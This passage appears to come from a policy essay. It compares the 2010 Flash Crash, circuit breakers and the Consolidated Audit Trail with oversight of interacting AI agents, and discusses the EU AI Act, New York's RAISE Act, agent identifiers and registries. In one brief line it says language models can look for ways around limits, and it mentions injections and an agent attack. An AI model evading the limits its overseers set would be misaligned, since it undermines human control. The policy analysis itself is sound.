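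High-frequency traders also got much of the blame. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied CFTC records that identified the account behind each E-Mini trade. They concluded that these traders had made the crash worse by taking the last good offers ahead of slower traders, but hadn't caused it. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

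In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel. They alleged that his orders had added to the selling pressure on 6 May 2010. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016, but how much he contributed to that day's crash is still disputed.

### Who received which duty

| Who | Duty | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
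| Brokers | Check each order before it reaches an exchange | Their own customers' orders |
| Exchanges | Limit or halt trading when prices move too far | Their own market, with common rules for halting all of them |
| Regulators | Obtain a record of every order | Share and options trading across all exchanges |

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. The SEC had proposed the rule before the crash, and it doesn't cover futures, where the crash began. A similar check on futures might still have allowed the sale, since the fund company could afford it and intended it.

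The exchanges' duties are more relevant to the crash. SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the securities industry, describes a ban on stub quotes and a system of price bands, which prevent most shares from trading more than 5%, 10% or 20% away from their average price over the previous five minutes. Trading across the whole market also halts when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day (JD Supra). A 7% fall usually stops trading for 15 minutes, and the fall on 6 May 2010 would have been large enough to trigger that halt.

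These limits haven't ended sudden swings. In *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), SEC staff describe a morning when the E-Mini fell to its 5% limit before the stock market opened. The revised market-wide halts were first used in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and stopped trading four times in ten days, according to NYSE.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after the 2020 halts, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' own association, found that selling pressure eased and that traders didn't rush to sell before a halt. The two studies mostly agree, but the falls in 2020 followed real bad news, so the findings are weaker evidence about a crash caused by trading programs themselves.

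The record of all orders, called the Consolidated Audit Trail, took longest. The SEC required the exchanges to build it in 2012, and they reported it complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. Before that, regulators had to combine separate records, which was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The new record leaves out futures, so investigators would still have to combine it with other data to follow a crash like the one in 2010. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* found a similar gap in US government bonds, where no regulator could see trading in both the bonds and their futures.

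### Where the comparison with AI fails

A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall 7% because every share has a price, but AI services have no common measure of trouble. A regulator could count transactions or failed checks, but a thousand agents giving wrong drug doses might not change either number.

Shares also pass through a small number of exchanges and licensed brokers, where regulators can put checks. But two AI agents can send each other messages over the ordinary internet. If a regulator ordered all agents of a certain kind to stop, it might not know where they were running or who could switch them off.

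The damage is also harder to reverse. The exchanges could cancel bad trades that evening, but nobody can undo an injection or make a leaked medical record private again. Even a pause can be dangerous. The five-second pause in E-Mini trading hurt almost no one, but a hospital that loses its medication assistant for an hour needs staff who remember how to order drugs without it.

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed fixed rules, while language models can discuss a limit and look for ways around it. The precedent therefore offers little guidance on what should trigger a pause for AI. It is more useful as evidence that parts that each behave sensibly can still fail together, and that a shared pause can help.

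### What brings a company under the AI laws

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk, for example because many businesses use them.

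A group of smaller services can stay below that threshold. Suppose ten companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the models work together. Their training adds up to twice the threshold, but the Act counts each model separately. If the ten services run on one large model, the Commission can examine that model, but it won't learn from that what the services do together.

Rules based on use come closer to covering the whole product. The hospital's assistant will probably count as high-risk however many parts it has. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents aren't necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's requirements for AI systems apply only to high-risk systems. They also worry that splitting enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities could delay action against agents. The SEC and CFTC had a similar split in 2010.

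Reports of serious incidents could give regulators a wider view. Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems will have to report theirs to national authorities once the rules for those systems apply. But a company can report an incident only if it recognises that its product was involved. If a family doctor's agent sends "weight 132" to a hospital's agent without giving the unit, both companies' logs may look normal.

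New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is aimed at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the bill for defining AI so broadly that it included systems that make simple predictions, although its provisions on stolen models were clearly meant for generative AI.

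Other measures rely on auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that asked for it, and the state's AB 1405 would have regulated the auditors themselves, for example by making them enrol with the state and avoid conflicts of interest.

| Law or bill | What triggers it | Does it cover a product made of many smaller services? |
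|---|---|---|
| EU rules on systemic risk | Computing used in training, or designation by the Commission | Only the developer of a model that qualifies |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | Use | Yes, if the product as a whole has a high-risk use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Computing used in training, and revenue | Only a large developer whose model is in the product |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | A developer's request for certification | Only if a developer seeks certification for it |
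| California's AB 1405, as introduced | An audit of an AI system | Only if someone audits the product |

Audits can uncover problems that a company would rather not find. But an audit of the laboratory wouldn't reveal that vendor 1's record reader omits units. Auditing every supplier separately can miss problems in how their services work together, just as testing every component separately can, so someone also has to audit the connections.

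Wang and colleagues recommend rules that target uses and effects, cover the whole chain of events leading to harm, and rely only sparingly on technical measures such as computing power. Such rules suit the hospital's assistant better than agents that find one another online and work together for an afternoon, because nobody declares what the group is for. Tomašev and colleagues warn that central oversight of large groups of agents may not be possible.

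### Identifiers and registries for agents

One proposal for filling this gap is to give each agent an identifier that it presents whenever it deals with another system. A registry would link the identifier to a company or person who is responsible for the agent. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues consider identifiers together with activity logs and live monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues also include an identity tied to a legal owner in their proposed four layers of defence.

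Suppose the family doctor's agent attaches its identifier to "weight 132". The hospital's agent confirms in the registry that the identifier is valid and stores it with the message. If the patient is later injured, an investigator can ask both companies for their logs and match the entries. The regulator can then check whether the same agent has sent weights without units to other hospitals, which neither company could easily do alone.

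The account numbers in the CFTC's records let Kirilenko and colleagues separate high-frequency traders from slower ones and compare what each group did as prices fell.

Agents are harder to label than trading accounts. Most of the agents in July's attack on Hugging Face were copies of one model, so investigators couldn't have worked out from the model's name alone which copy did what. Each copy would need its own number and a record of which agent started it. A criminal could also run an agent without registering it. Hospitals and banks could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, much as exchanges accept orders only through approved firms, but that would protect only the institutions that check for registration.

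Identifiers would help most with tracing harm afterwards. To stop harm earlier, a regulator would also need live information and a reason to act on it. Regulators could sensibly start with agents that can order medicines or move money, where mistakes are serious and the receiving organisation already checks who is asking.

### Objections to central oversight

The Consolidated Audit Trail shows that regulators can greatly underestimate costs. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was more than $248 million. The plan had allowed for roughly 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion in 2024. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate.

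Somebody also has to pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC's method of dividing the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail was arbitrary and threw it out, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) reports that the method had in practice left brokers and their customers with the bill.

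For AI, the burden could fall hardest on small suppliers. Vendor 2 might need almost as many lawyers and engineers to meet a reporting rule as a company a hundred times its size. Thresholds based on revenue or computing power spare it this expense but create the gap that identifiers are supposed to fill. Regulators could compromise by asking vendor 2 only to label its messages and making the integrator keep the full log.

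A record of everything agents do would also include what people ask them to do. Even the audit trail for share trades proved too intrusive. The SEC first let the exchanges leave out social security numbers and dates of birth, then names and addresses, and in January 2026 it let them delete personal details already collected. Regulators now have to use older systems to find out who is behind a trade. A registry for medical agents could likewise hold only the companies' details and leave patients' records with the hospital, but investigations would be slower.

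Central oversight also concentrates power. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC concluded the audit trail was difficult to run because it has 29 owners. The SEC (2026) proposed in November to take direct control and pay its own costs with money from Congress. That would clarify who is in charge, but whoever runs a registry of agents could also put a company out of business by removing its agents, so the company would need a quick way to appeal.

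Whoever controls data can also shut out critics. Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to estimate how much high-frequency trading costs slower traders, but couldn't because the CFTC had cut off academics' access to the records after their first results appeared. A law that creates a registry should therefore give independent researchers a right to study it, with personal details removed.

Regulators may lack the skill to use the information they collect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise, which governments struggle to pay for. They also warn that letting companies help write technical standards could weaken the rules. Reed and colleagues think supervision after the event no longer manages the risk well, and want regulators to become more active. In 2010, two experienced regulators needed nearly five months to explain a market crash that lasted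 minutes, even though they already supervised those markets. An agency new to AI would probably need longer, unless it had hired investigators before the first accident.
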